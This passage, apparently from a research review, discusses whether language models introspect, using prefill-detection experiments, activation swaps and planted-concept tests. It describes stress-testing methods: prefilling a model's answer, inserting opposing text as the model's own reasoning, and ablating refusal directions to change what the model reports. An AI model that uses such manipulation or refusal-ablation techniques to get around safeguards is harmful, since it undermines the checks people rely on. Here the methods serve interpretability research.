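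Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied the comparison further in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its answer with "Haggis is". After the model answered, they asked it whether someone had prefilled the opening. Across five subjects, including food and sport, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Later tokens can access the user's message only through the keys and values stored there. When the researchers replaced these with the keys and values from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

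The reverse edit also worked. When the model had chosen its own topic and the researchers swapped in a request for a different one, the model wrongly reported a prefill in all eight subjects they tried, although the timing of the swap mattered in some. A swap could change this report even after the model had finished its answer, when the answer and its activations were no longer affected. The report must therefore depend on how well the answer matches what the model has stored at the user's message.

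This is good evidence that the model makes a comparison, but it doesn't establish that one of the things compared is an intention. The swap replaced everything stored at the message, including the request, and any reader who believed the user had asked about haggis would expect an answer about haggis. The experiments that copied a whole grid into GPT-OSS-20B had the same weakness. Changing only the planned topic, while leaving the request as "think of a food", would settle whether an intention is involved.

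The late swaps also suggest that the model makes this comparison only when it is about to give its verdict, whereas a control loop would need it during writing. The model does have a surprise signal during writing, which measures how unlikely it had predicted the latest token to be. Steering towards high surprise made the model spread its next prediction over more tokens. But surprise compares an event with a prediction, as a temporal-difference error does, and greater uncertainty doesn't by itself bring the text back to a target. Surprise also plays no part in the verdict, since the component of the swap along the surprise directions had no effect.

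### Noticing a disturbance without correcting it

Other researchers have repeated Lindsey's planted-concept test and reached a narrower conclusion. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two large open models could detect that something was unusual but often named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces such reports to features that respond to planted vectors and suppress a second group of features. Unless suppressed, the second group stops the model from claiming to have noticed anything. Ablating the refusal directions raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but with false alarms in 7.3 per cent of trials.

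*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical. The models it tested couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input, so their reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also cites the objection that steering can shift answers to yes-or-no questions towards "yes", although this doesn't undermine harder versions of the test. Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 for this shift using unrelated questions and found none.

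These criticisms concern planted concepts, but they also affect what the test with disowned words could show about a setpoint. A model can detect an irregularity by comparing its current state with what is normal in that context, and what is normal needn't be a goal. A signal that doesn't identify what is wrong also gives no direction for a correction.

A model may not need to notice a disturbance to correct for it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured noticing and correction separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions as not its own, with no false alarms. Where it did best, with text inserted as its reasoning, it returned to its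 usual preference in 48.6 per cent of cases, more often than it noticed the insertion.

Across eight models, how often a model noticed the inserted reasoning was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with how often it returned to its usual answer. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models notice it much more often but had little consistent effect on whether they returned. Whether they returned depended mainly on whether the text contradicted their preference.

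A model that returns to its usual answer, such as favouring independent games, after someone pushes it away behaves as if it were defending a setpoint. However, a constant tendency to favour that answer would also bring the model back whenever it had another chance to choose. The usual answer would then be an operating point, and the model would have no stored preference to compare its text against.
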